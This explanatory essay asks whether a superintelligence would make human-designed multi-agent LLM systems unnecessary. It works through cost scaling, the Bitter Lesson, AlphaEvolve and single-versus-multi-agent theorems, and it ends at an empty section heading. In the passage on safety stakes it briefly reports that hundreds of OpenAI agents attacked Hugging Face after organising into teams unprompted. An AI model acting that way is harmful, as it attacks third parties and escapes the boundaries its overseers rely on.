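# Would a superintelligence make human-designed modular agent systems unnecessary?

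## What the question is and where it comes from

People who build software on language models, AI systems that read and write text, often split a large job among several programs. One plans, a few others search or write code, and another checks the result. Developers call each of these programs an agent, meaning that a language model in it chooses actions or carries out a task, usually with tools such as a web search. A multi-agent system is several agents, or several separate runs of one model, that pass results to each other. So far, human engineers have made most of the decisions about what each agent does and what it passes on. People disagree about whether that work would still have any value once superintelligence arrives, meaning AI that outperforms the best people in every intellectual field, including AI research.

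The dispute comes from *Position*, a paper by Meyerson and Qiu (2025) for the machine-learning conference ICML. They criticized engineers for assigning roles to agents by intuition, as if staffing an office. On the slides for their talk, they wrote in capitals that such arrangements are not at all close to the best possible one. They want designers to work out how the cost of a system grows as its tasks grow without limit, a method called asymptotic analysis.

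Near the end of the paper, Meyerson and Qiu take up three objections. Two are practical objections that engineers would find the savings anyway, or could tune each system for its workload. The third, which they label Alternative View 3, is more fundamental. On this view, language models are improving so fast that AI will surpass human AI researchers before anyone needs to run large modular systems in the real world. The AI will then do whatever cost analysis it sees fit, find the new algorithms itself, and, in their words, "optimize everything better than humans ever could". They call this the strongest current case against their position.

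They reply first that progress in language models themselves may slow or stop, so a separate line of work is worth having. Second, they argue that splitting work among agents is essential to making the best use of resources in the limit, since a superintelligence would not use its full power to add single digits.

Very large multi-agent systems are already running, contrary to the part of the objection that forecast superintelligence would come first. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous problem in mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Anthropic had one model coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Whether anyone needed that many agents is less clear. Noam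 Brown, the OpenAI researcher who speaks for this work, told an interviewer that the multi-agent method deserved less than a tenth of the credit for the mathematics, and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

### Three claims in one objection

Someone who nods along to Alternative View 3 has probably agreed to three things at once:

- Nobody will need people to design agent systems.
- The AI will throw away the designs that people have already made.
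- The best system will have no separate parts, just one very capable agent working through everything.

Someone who raises the objection is committed only to the claim about designers. In the objection, the superintelligence even finds insights that lead to "scaled agentic systems", which sounds like more parts rather than none. The reply about single-digit addition addresses only the claim about parts. Meyerson and Qiu accept that a superintelligence would decide for itself how to use its computing resources, but they say it would have to use their method to do so.

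A system can have parts without having a human designer. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026, is a small example. It can act as an orchestrator, the part of a multi-agent system that assigns tasks and combines results. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator learned through trial and reward whether, when and how to split a task. The paper reports that it can divide a job among up to 100 subagents, with no engineer specifying the division, roles or workflow in advance.

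People still influenced the outcome through training. The orchestrator tended to fall back on working alone, so the Kimi Team gave it an extra reward for creating subagents. They added another for subtasks that the subagents finished, because otherwise the orchestrator could collect the first reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. They reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, but they had also written training tasks that favour splitting up the work. An AI trained without these rewards and tasks might have settled on working alone. The example therefore shows that the two claims are distinct, but not whether a superintelligence would divide its work among subagents or do it alone.

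The claim about designers is also not yet true in every case. In September 2026, dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they worked on a platform that researchers had built, which kept a map of which theorems depended on which.

The claim about existing designs is also separate. A superintelligence might keep a human design because the design is good enough, or because too much else depends on it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from ordinary computing of an interface that stayed the same while the hardware changed completely. The command that reads a file works the same way on a disk pack from the 1970s and on a modern drive.

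### The basic terms, on one ledger

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses the running example of checking a ledger of 100 transactions, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400 tokens of records. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so any information it needs must be in its context, which is all the text it receives for that call. A harness is the code around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions and sets the order of steps. In the ledger job, the model outputs a request for the records of transaction 12, and the harness fetches them, adds them to the context and calls the model again. Harnesses also contain guesses about what a model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic's engineers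 warn that those guesses become outdated as models improve.

An agent is a model together with its harness, though usage varies a little. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models that autonomously use tools in a loop. Meyerson and Qiu count any self-contained program that has a specific role and is driven by a language model, so a single call that checks one line of the ledger would qualify.

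A single agent works through all 100 transactions in one continuous record. By the last one, its context has grown to 41,000 tokens. The alternative is decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones, solving them separately and combining the results. Ten agents could each take ten transactions. After transaction 10, the first agent writes a 300-token summary with the running balance and anything suspicious, and the next agent starts from the instructions and that summary. This transfer is called a handoff. An orchestrator could assign transactions to the agents and put together the final answer. The whole arrangement is a modular architecture, a system built from parts with defined roles and limited exchanges between them.

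Information is lost when one agent summarizes its work for the next. Suppose that, in a list of transactions, the payment on line 83 reverses a charge on line 12, but the first summaries left out the charge because it looked harmless. The agent that reads line 83 can't tell that the payment is a reversal.

A task can be split more or less finely. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write *s* for the number of steps in a task and *m* for the number that each agent gets. One agent does the whole task when *m* = *s*, and each line of the ledger has its own agent when *m* = 1. For the ten-line agents above, *m* = 10.

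### Three levels of division

"Parts" can mean different things depending on where one looks, and an answer at one level need not carry over to the next.

Division can happen inside the network. Kimi K2.5 contains 384 smaller networks, which engineers call experts, and uses eight of them for each token. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 32 billion of them at a time. Users don't see this division, and in the ledger job the model would count as a single agent.

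Work can also be divided between successive calls to one model. An agent whose context is filling up can write itself a summary, drop the older text and continue. Anthropic calls this compaction. Anchan and Sen discuss a similar method, folding finished work out of the context, and describe it as decomposition without a second agent. They add that such methods lose information just as a handoff does. This happens because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

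Work can also be divided between separate agents. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the search and starts subagents, each with its own context, to look into different aspects at the same time and report back. Separate agents can work in parallel, which successive calls cannot. They can also run on different models. In July 2026 Anthropic was recommending that its expensive Fable 5 model do the planning and hand the work to the cheaper Sonnet 5. On a test of finding obscure facts online, this gave 96 percent of Fable 5's performance at 46 percent of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

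For a job done strictly in order, like the ledger, one agent that compacts its context nine times differs mostly in name from ten agents that hand over nine summaries. So someone who says a single agent will be enough, but lets that agent compact its context, has already accepted a good deal of decomposition.

### How costs grow

Statements about what is best "in the limit" are statements about growth, and the ledger can show what they mean. Count as cost the number of tokens the model reads, added up over all steps. (Meyerson and Qiu also multiply by the size of the model, which makes no difference when the model is the same throughout.)

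A single agent reads 1,000 + 400*t* tokens at step *t*, which adds up to 200*L*² + 1,200*L* tokens over a ledger of *L* transactions. If each agent instead handles ten transactions, the first reads 32,000 tokens and each later one reads 35,000, because it rereads the 300-token summary at each of its ten steps. The total is then 3,500*L* − 3,000 tokens when *L* is a multiple of ten.

| Transactions | Tokens read, one agent | Tokens read, ten transactions per agent | Ratio |
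|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 million | 0.347 million | 6 |
| 1,000 | 201 million | 3.50 million | 58 |
| 10,000 | 20,012 million | 35.0 million | 572 |

Making the ledger ten times as long multiplies the divided system's cost by about ten and the single agent's by nearly a hundred. Computer scientists write the single agent's cost as Θ(*L*²), which means that for large *L* it stays between two fixed multiples of *L*², here 200*L*² and 1,400*L*². The divided system's cost is Θ(*L*).

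The notation omits constant factors by design. If a provider charges only a tenth of the price for text that the model has read before, the 200 shrinks to about 20, but the *L*² remains. The divided system is still cheaper for a large enough ledger. For a ledger of ten lines, dividing the work saves no money because both designs are then one agent reading the same 32,000 tokens.

This sum counts only reading, so it leaves out the work of writing summaries and, more seriously, the consequences of missing the charge on line 12. A single agent that compacts its context every ten transactions also gets Θ(*L*) growth, so the growth argument supports short contexts but doesn't by itself justify separate agents.

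### What hangs on it

The question matters for catastrophic risk because some safety proposals rely on dividing an AI system into parts, with boundaries that people choose and can inspect. Meyerson and Qiu say that decomposed systems can be easier to interpret and audit than one opaque AI doing the same task, and therefore safer. If the best system has no parts, anyone who wants those boundaries has to give up some performance to get them. Even a system with parts may not be safe enough if the AI chooses how to divide the work. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Understanding AI reports that they had sorted themselves into teams and divided up the work unprompted.

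There are four main positions. The first, the narrow form of Alternative View 3, is that a superintelligence would do the design work itself, and do it better than people. The second is more radical and holds that one sufficiently capable agent would be enough, because dividing the work only makes up for weaknesses that a better model would not have. The third, held by Meyerson and Qiu, is that dividing the work stays necessary however capable the AI becomes, because using full power on every small task wastes resources. The fourth is that, for safety, people should keep parts that they designed and can inspect, even if a system without them would perform better. Only the second and third contradict each other outright. Someone can believe, for example, that a superintelligence will take over the design work and that the systems it designs will have many parts.

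## The case that a superintelligence would do the design work itself

Written out in full, the narrow form of Alternative View 3 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designing an agent system is a kind of algorithmic research.
2. AI will become better than people at algorithmic research.
3. It will do so before anyone needs human designs for very large agent systems.
4. Therefore AI's designs will supersede the human ones.

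Meyerson and Qiu would find it hard to deny that design is research. They define an agent system as an algorithm in which a language model performs at least one step, so deciding how many lines of the ledger each agent gets is a choice between algorithms. They also expect methods for splitting tasks automatically to rely on language models.

The premise about timing is the weakest, since companies already run thousands of agents together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also describes four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and on one of them superintelligence emerges from very large collectives of agents. Someone would then have to make very large agent systems work before any superintelligence existed to design them. Without the timing premise, the argument can still conclude that AI would eventually supersede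 human designs, but those designs would be useful until then, so working on them now would not be pointless.

The case depends mostly on the premise that AI will outdo people at research. Anyone who supposes that a superintelligence exists grants this by definition. A critic can still doubt that such an AI is coming, or that an AI able to produce better designs would replace the old ones. The evidence for the premise is a pattern in the history of AI and the algorithms that AI has recently discovered.

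### The Bitter Lesson

The historical pattern is named after *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, by a large margin. He says this is because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can do little to improve a program except add what they know. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the added knowledge tends to get in the way of using it.

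Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later. This time learning mattered as well, because the winning programs taught themselves to judge positions by playing against themselves.
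- **Speech.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges, cylinders or other features that people had picked out. Modern neural networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and a few similar assumptions.

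His advice is to build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and let them find the structure of the world for themselves.

This may not apply to agent systems. All four cases are about what a program knows of its subject, whereas dividing work among agents is about how to organize computation. Sutton does include "multiple agents" in a list of things that researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about, but the list is about the contents of minds, and its other items are space, objects and symmetries. He means how an AI represents other agents in the world, so the phrase isn't an argument against building an AI out of several agents.

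Some agent design does look like the habit Sutton criticizes. An engineer who sets up a planner, a programmer and a reviewer because software companies employ such people is building in human assumptions about how to do the work. With the roles fixed, the system has no useful way to use extra computation. But an orchestrator that can start three subagents or three hundred can use extra computation to search more, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. So the lesson is a decent reason to expect hand-written roles to disappear, but it gives little reason to think systems will stop dividing up work.

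The four cases also support the idea of AI designers less than they first appear to, because they show researchers replacing one human design with a more general human design. People chose search and learning, and worked out how to make them run well on the machines of the day. In chess, programs built on human knowledge of the game lost to programs built on human knowledge of search. The premise that AI will also take over the choice of method needs support from examples of AI inventing methods.

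### Two problems that had resisted people

The best example so far comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The obvious approach is to check, for every pair, whether the list contains the number that would cancel their sum, which takes roughly *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two places in a network of *n* places, and the textbook methods take roughly *n*³ steps.

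Decades of work on both problems had sped up the known methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. Many researchers came to treat the exponents 2 and 3 as lower limits. They used these limits to argue that other problems must be hard, by showing that a fast method for one of those would also give a fast method for one of these two.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams disproved both conjectured lower bounds. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths. An internal Anthropic model, a version of Claude, found the algorithm behind both results. An Anthropic employee was using the model to look into open problems in cryptography and had asked it to check and improve some constructions. It produced the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million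 output tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two professors, who simplified it, strengthened it and derived further consequences. Claude later verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The method starts with earlier researchers' techniques for turning both problems into a question about the product of two long, thin matrices, which are grids of numbers. Only some entries of the product matter, but the usual fast methods compute all of them. Claude adapted a method Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, forming a tree. The new version computes only the branches needed for the relevant entries. Most of the analysis goes into showing that these entries share enough branches for this to save work.

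Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in fast matrix multiplication, mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities, without success. The result is good evidence for the premise about research because AI succeeded on at least one problem where leading experts had failed with a similar approach.

The practical saving is another story. For a list of a billion numbers, the ratio between the old step count and the new one is

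*n*² / *n*^1.9992 = *n*^0.0008 = (10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017.

A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 32 years for the *n*² steps, and the new exponent would save about six months. That saving assumes that the two methods differ only in the exponent, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constant factors in the new algorithms "enormous". If the new method's constant were only twice as large as the old one's, the two methods would take equal time when *n*^0.0008 reached 2, at a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

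The paper on the new 3SUM algorithm predicts that the exponents will improve, and it leaves out some slightly better ones because the algorithms were much more complicated. For now, though, nobody would run the new algorithm to save time. Giving each agent ten lines of the ledger, which needs no research, reduced the amount of reading from *L*² to *L*. That saving was easier to find because the original arrangement was wasteful, whereas experts had already worked on 3SUM for decades. Still, if most of the savings in agent systems are that easy, people can make them now, and a superintelligence would have less left to find.

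### AlphaEvolve

The main evidence for savings in systems that people use comes from a Google DeepMind program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts with working code and a scoring function, both supplied by a person. Language models read earlier attempts and their scores, then propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version and saves the promising ones in a database, which it uses as a source of examples for the next round.

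One task was scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, where a machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processors are idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the machines that could take a given job, testing candidates in a simulator on records of past workloads. The best candidate was a formula a few lines long. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred this approach to a trained neural network partly because engineers can read and debug the resulting code.

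In another task, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on many details of the chip and the data. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The work took days, where engineers had needed months. The AI took over the designer's job and found a better way to divide the multiplication into parts.

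AlphaEvolve also sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a standard piece of code inside language models, by 32 percent, even though a compiler had already heavily optimized it. Its removal of some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips is much weaker evidence, because ordinary chip-design software independently found the same saving later in the design process.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the program as now a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the program found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 percent the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each unit a user asks to save.

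Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after the tool explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Klarna's engineers said these included "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Google picked the examples for a product launch, so they are weak evidence of how often the tool fails.

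The gains are real, but most of those inside Google are modest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make AI training about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of the field's progress.

AlphaEvolve is also a modular system that people designed. When Novikov and colleagues switched off individual components, such as the database of earlier attempts, results got significantly worse. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an open-source system of the same type. A plainer version of its search needed more than twice as many trials to match the full design in packing 26 circles into a square. In these cases AI beat expert designs while working inside a search procedure that other experts had designed. The 3SUM session, with no human input along the way, is a sign that such procedures may matter less as models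 improve, but it is one session on a very different kind of problem.

### Design without a score

All of these successes had a clear test. A proof can be run through a checker, and a kernel's running time can be measured. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it handles only problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator. Much design work can't be evaluated this way, and AI that excels at the work that can might still be mediocre at the rest.

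People who use AlphaEvolve still have to define what counts as a good solution. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who wondered how the method would carry over to ordinary business software, with its "unclear success criteria". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. When the retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand, the scoring function had to weigh the next seven days against the next 28. It also had to penalize forecasts that were too low, which required someone at Coolblue to know that empty shelves were the outcome to avoid.

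Agent systems fall somewhere in between. Counting tokens is easy, and so is checking whether a ledger agent found errors that a tester had planted. Scoring a market analysis written by ten agents is much harder. Even an easy score can mislead. An evaluator that tried only ten-line ledgers would miss the savings from dividing the work on longer ones. Meyerson and Qiu have this worry about automatic tuning in general, and expect that most improvements found on today's workloads won't help at larger scales.

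The most direct support for the argument would be an AI-designed agent system whose advantage over human designs is useful today and keeps growing with the size of the task, but none of these results is such a system. AlphaEvolve's infrastructure savings are practical, but they are specific to Google's current machines and workloads. The 3SUM result holds at every scale but saves no time in practice.

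The objection is a fair reason to discount today's evidence, but it is a much weaker argument against the conclusion once a superintelligence exists. When people can't score a design automatically, they rely on experience, small trials and users' opinions, and an AI that outperformed the best people in every field would be better at weighing those too. The 3SUM case also shows a model finding a valuable target that nobody had set for it.

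People's remaining job would be to say what they want. Novikov and colleagues already describe AlphaEvolve this way, with the human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that engineers at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, keep control of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. In the ledger example, a person would decide that a missed reversal is worse than a late report, and the AI would decide how many agents read the transactions. Under that arrangement, people would not need to design the agent system, except where they want a particular structure for its own sake, such as a boundary that an auditor can inspect.

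### Would it throw the old designs away?

Even if AI can design better than people, its designs may not supersede ours, because a superintelligence might reuse what people have built. AI's discoveries so far rely heavily on human work. The new 3SUM algorithm uses Coppersmith's method and an algebraic identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got from there to 3SUM and shortest paths through conversions that people had devised for the opposite purpose, to show that problems were hard. AlphaEvolve developed its scheduling formula from the one Google was already using. The formula also works inside Borg, Google's human-designed scheduler, which first determines which machines can run a job.

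This is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because the engineers limited AlphaEvolve to small changes and did not give it the option of replacing Borg. In the matrix kernel, it could change the tile sizes but not the underlying mathematics, which guaranteed that the answers stayed correct.

A better reason to expect reuse is that finding and testing a new design takes computation, and the replacement may bring new errors. The effort is worthwhile when the system is large or runs all the time, as Google's data centres do, but it would never be worthwhile for a ten-line ledger. A superintelligence that used its resources well would also handle a list of a billion numbers with one of the old human methods for 3SUM rather than the new algorithm. By the same reasoning, it would replace human designs first in the very large systems that Meyerson and Qiu care about, where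 a small percentage improvement is worth a lot.

Reuse wouldn't make human designers necessary again, since the AI would decide what to keep, but it does affect how much today's work is worth. A set of roles written around one model's weaknesses may not outlast that model, while a general idea can last much longer. Schönhage's identity, for example, was 45 years old when Claude found a new use for it. Meyerson and Qiu hope their own method of analysis will last in a similar way, and remark that having a superintelligence use it would be "not such a bad academic legacy".

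## The case that one agent is enough in the limit

A superintelligence that took over the design work might decide that the best system is a single agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a similar claim in a September 2025 post, quoted in issue *AI #134* of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. He was replying to a user who had praised a paper in which a simple research agent, trained by trial and reward, beat complicated multi-agent systems. Yudkowsky wrote that, in the limit, a group of agents has "zero alpha" over a single one "on any task, ever". Alpha is an investor's term for returns above the market's.

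He connected this to the Bitter Lesson. In his view, someone who writes a multi-agent framework is awkwardly coding by hand what training could build into a single agent. He added that a multi-agent system with more computing power can obviously beat a more efficient single agent.

The claim about the limit is broader than the remark about training because it covers every division of work among agents, including those an AI designs, and not only frameworks that people write.

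Mowshowitz replied that this is one of many things that are true in the limit and false in practice, though he agreed that the better the agents are for the task, the more unified a solution you want. He had already given two reasons for using several agents: they can work in parallel, and a specialist may be better or more efficient than a generalist. Better models weaken the case for specialists, but several copies of a brilliant agent would still finish a divisible job sooner than one.

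Two arguments could support the claim in Yudkowsky's post, which contains no proof. One is that a single agent can imitate any group of agents. The other is that messages between agents can lose information but never add any.

### One agent playing every part

A single agent could reproduce the work of any system in which ten agents, all running on the same model, pass messages to each other. It would go through the same steps in the same order, following each agent's instructions in turn and writing the same messages, and would reach the same answer. It could also change the steps whenever it saw something better to do, so the best single agent does at least as well as the best group.

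Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, turn the imitation step into a formal proposition. It covers systems whose agents share one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the order of work. There are three conditions:

- The tools always respond in the same way to the same input.
- The choice of who acts next depends only on the visible record.
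- Both versions pick their words by a fixed rule or use the same random numbers.

One model playing all the roles in a single conversation then produces the same records with the same probabilities, because the single-agent and multi-agent versions give the same text to the same model at every step. In experiments that mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one agent matched the multi-agent versions on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, and cost less. Xu and colleagues exclude systems that combine different models, although their single agent matched one of those too in a pilot test.

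The argument requires the single agent to have the whole group's computing budget. If ten agents use 1,000 tokens each, the single agent must have 10,000. Yudkowsky's qualification covers this requirement.

The single agent also needs enough time to do every role one after another. If ten subagents each spend an hour in a different archive, the group finishes in little more than an hour, while the single agent takes ten hours.

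Memory is the hardest requirement. The single agent's context must hold everything the ten contexts held, and the model must use it as well as the ten agents did. The proposition avoids this difficulty because every role sees the same shared record, whereas in many real systems each agent sees only its own part. A single agent could copy that arrangement by clearing its context between roles, but it would then be dividing the work into separate parts.

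Whether one agent is cheaper than several depends on how rereading is counted. Xu and colleagues count only the new text at each step, because a model can store its computations for text it has already read. On that count, one agent reads 41,000 tokens for the 100-line ledger and ten agents read 52,700, because each must read the instructions and most also read a summary. If rereading stored text costs a tenth of the full price, the total is equivalent to about 249,000 full-price tokens for one agent and 82,000 for ten, so dividing the work is cheaper.

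A group can also imitate a single agent by letting one member do the whole job while the others sit idle, so the best group does at least as well as the best single agent. The two therefore tie, which is all that "zero alpha" requires. Showing that one agent is *better* requires finding a disadvantage to dividing the work. One candidate comes from the argument about messages.

### What a summary can lose

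*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. According to this theorem, processing your data can only reduce your power to predict from it, unless you have another source of information (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017).

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that one agent writes for the next. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much reading *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Its unit is the bit, the amount that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The proof has four steps:

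1. The messages come from *C*, with no other source of information about *Y*. Someone who already has *C* therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*, which means that *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = 0.
2. Adding up the information in *C* and *M* together gives the same total whichever comes first: *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*).
3. Dropping the zero leaves *I*(*Y*; *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*).
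4. The last term is never negative, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

The last term, *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*), is the information about *Y* that the handoff lost, which someone who has read only the messages could still learn from the original documents.

Suppose two documents each contain one bit, a 0 or a 1, chosen by separate coin tosses, and the task is to say whether the bits differ (their exclusive-or). An agent that reads both documents is right 100 percent of the time. If it instead passes a second agent a summary that keeps only one of the bits, the second agent can only guess, because the missing bit is equally likely to match or differ. It is right 50 percent of the time. Although the summary keeps half the facts, it contains no information about the answer, so the equation in step 3 becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

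A summary containing both bits, or just the word "different" or "same", would have lost nothing. The inequality rules out a gain from the handoff but doesn't imply a loss.

Tran and Kiela use the imitation argument again to get from information to accuracy. An agent that has *C* could write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the recipient's.

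### A test with equal budgets

Multi-agent systems usually do more reasoning than single agents, and may outperform them for that reason alone. Tran and Kiela therefore gave every system the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each question came from the FRAMES or MuSiQue collection and required linking several facts.

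The single agent could spend the whole budget in one run, while each of five multi-agent designs had to divide it among its agents. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the parallel-roles design, a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers work side by side. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other. Of the other two designs, one splits the question into independent parts and the other has a judge choose among separate answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both collections.

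| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because the models could do almost no useful reasoning with so few. From 1,000 tokens up, the sequential design trails the single agent by three to four points. This design matches the theorem most closely, since it differs from the single agent mainly in passing messages. The other two designs in the table nearly catch up, and at 10,000 tokens parallel roles trails by only 0.3 points. With a large token budget, the averages look closer to the tie from the imitation argument than to a win for the single agent.

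Individual results vary. On MuSiQue, the harder collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points higher with debate than as a standard single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more, although the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. Telling the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering closed more than half of that gap on average.

The two approaches also fail on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that the sequential system got wrong, and the sequential system correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes led it away from the question. The single agent answered more questions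 correctly overall while using about half as many thinking tokens.

Tran and Kiela also compared several generations of Gemini without a token limit. Better models improved both the single agent and the sequential system, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Tran and Kiela describe this pattern as stable, so it gives little support to Mowshowitz's view that better agents favour more unified solutions. The tests used only text and no tools.

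### A centre that sees everything

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general theorem in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They model a network of agents that pass messages, never in a loop, to reach a final decision. Some outside information, such as the user's request, reaches every agent, while some, such as the result of a database search, may reach only one.

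They compare this network with a single decision maker at the centre who receives all the same outside information and makes the best possible use of it. This ideal decision maker is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The theorem is

E[ℓ(*A*, *Y*)] ≥ *V*(*S*).

Here *A* is the network's decision, *Y* is the truth, and ℓ is the penalty for deciding *A* when the truth is *Y*. The left side is the network's average penalty, and *V*(*S*) is the lowest average penalty achievable with the outside information *S*. The network can't do better than *V*(*S*) because the agents only process *S* or add randomness, so the decision depends on the truth only through *S*.

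The size of the gap depends on how much relevant information the messages lose. Suppose that all the agents start from the same evidence and the system has to give probabilities for the possible answers. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Communicating through messages then raises the average penalty by exactly *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*), the lost information from the proof above, which is one full bit for the summary that dropped a bit. In a chain of agents, these losses add up.

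Engineers can use the theorem to judge whether an extra agent is worth having. A reviewer that only rereads draft code can't improve on the ideal decision maker's result, but one that runs the code and reports whether it works adds new information. In one experiment by Ao and colleagues, access to a lookup tool raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on questions about 200 invented entities from 24.3 to 82.7 percent.

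Their results for passing messages come from an extreme design that few engineers would build. Only the first agent in each chain saw the question, and in the three-agent chain it was told to analyse the question without answering it. On 200 four-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7 percent alone, 43.5 percent as a chain of three agents and 22.5 percent as a chain of five, which is worse than guessing. On a set of 50 questions, a chain of three scored 75.2 percent when the agents passed on a probability for each option and 58.1 percent when they passed on prose. Much of the loss was therefore due to the way the agents wrote their messages.

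Other theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) concerns networks whose agents become more accurate over time. Under its assumptions, each agent lags behind an ideal central system by a delay that no decentralized strategy can remove. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) includes, as a "sanity check", a version of the theorem for a centre with unlimited context. It implies that hierarchies are necessary only when full centralization is impossible or too expensive.

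### What the theorems leave out

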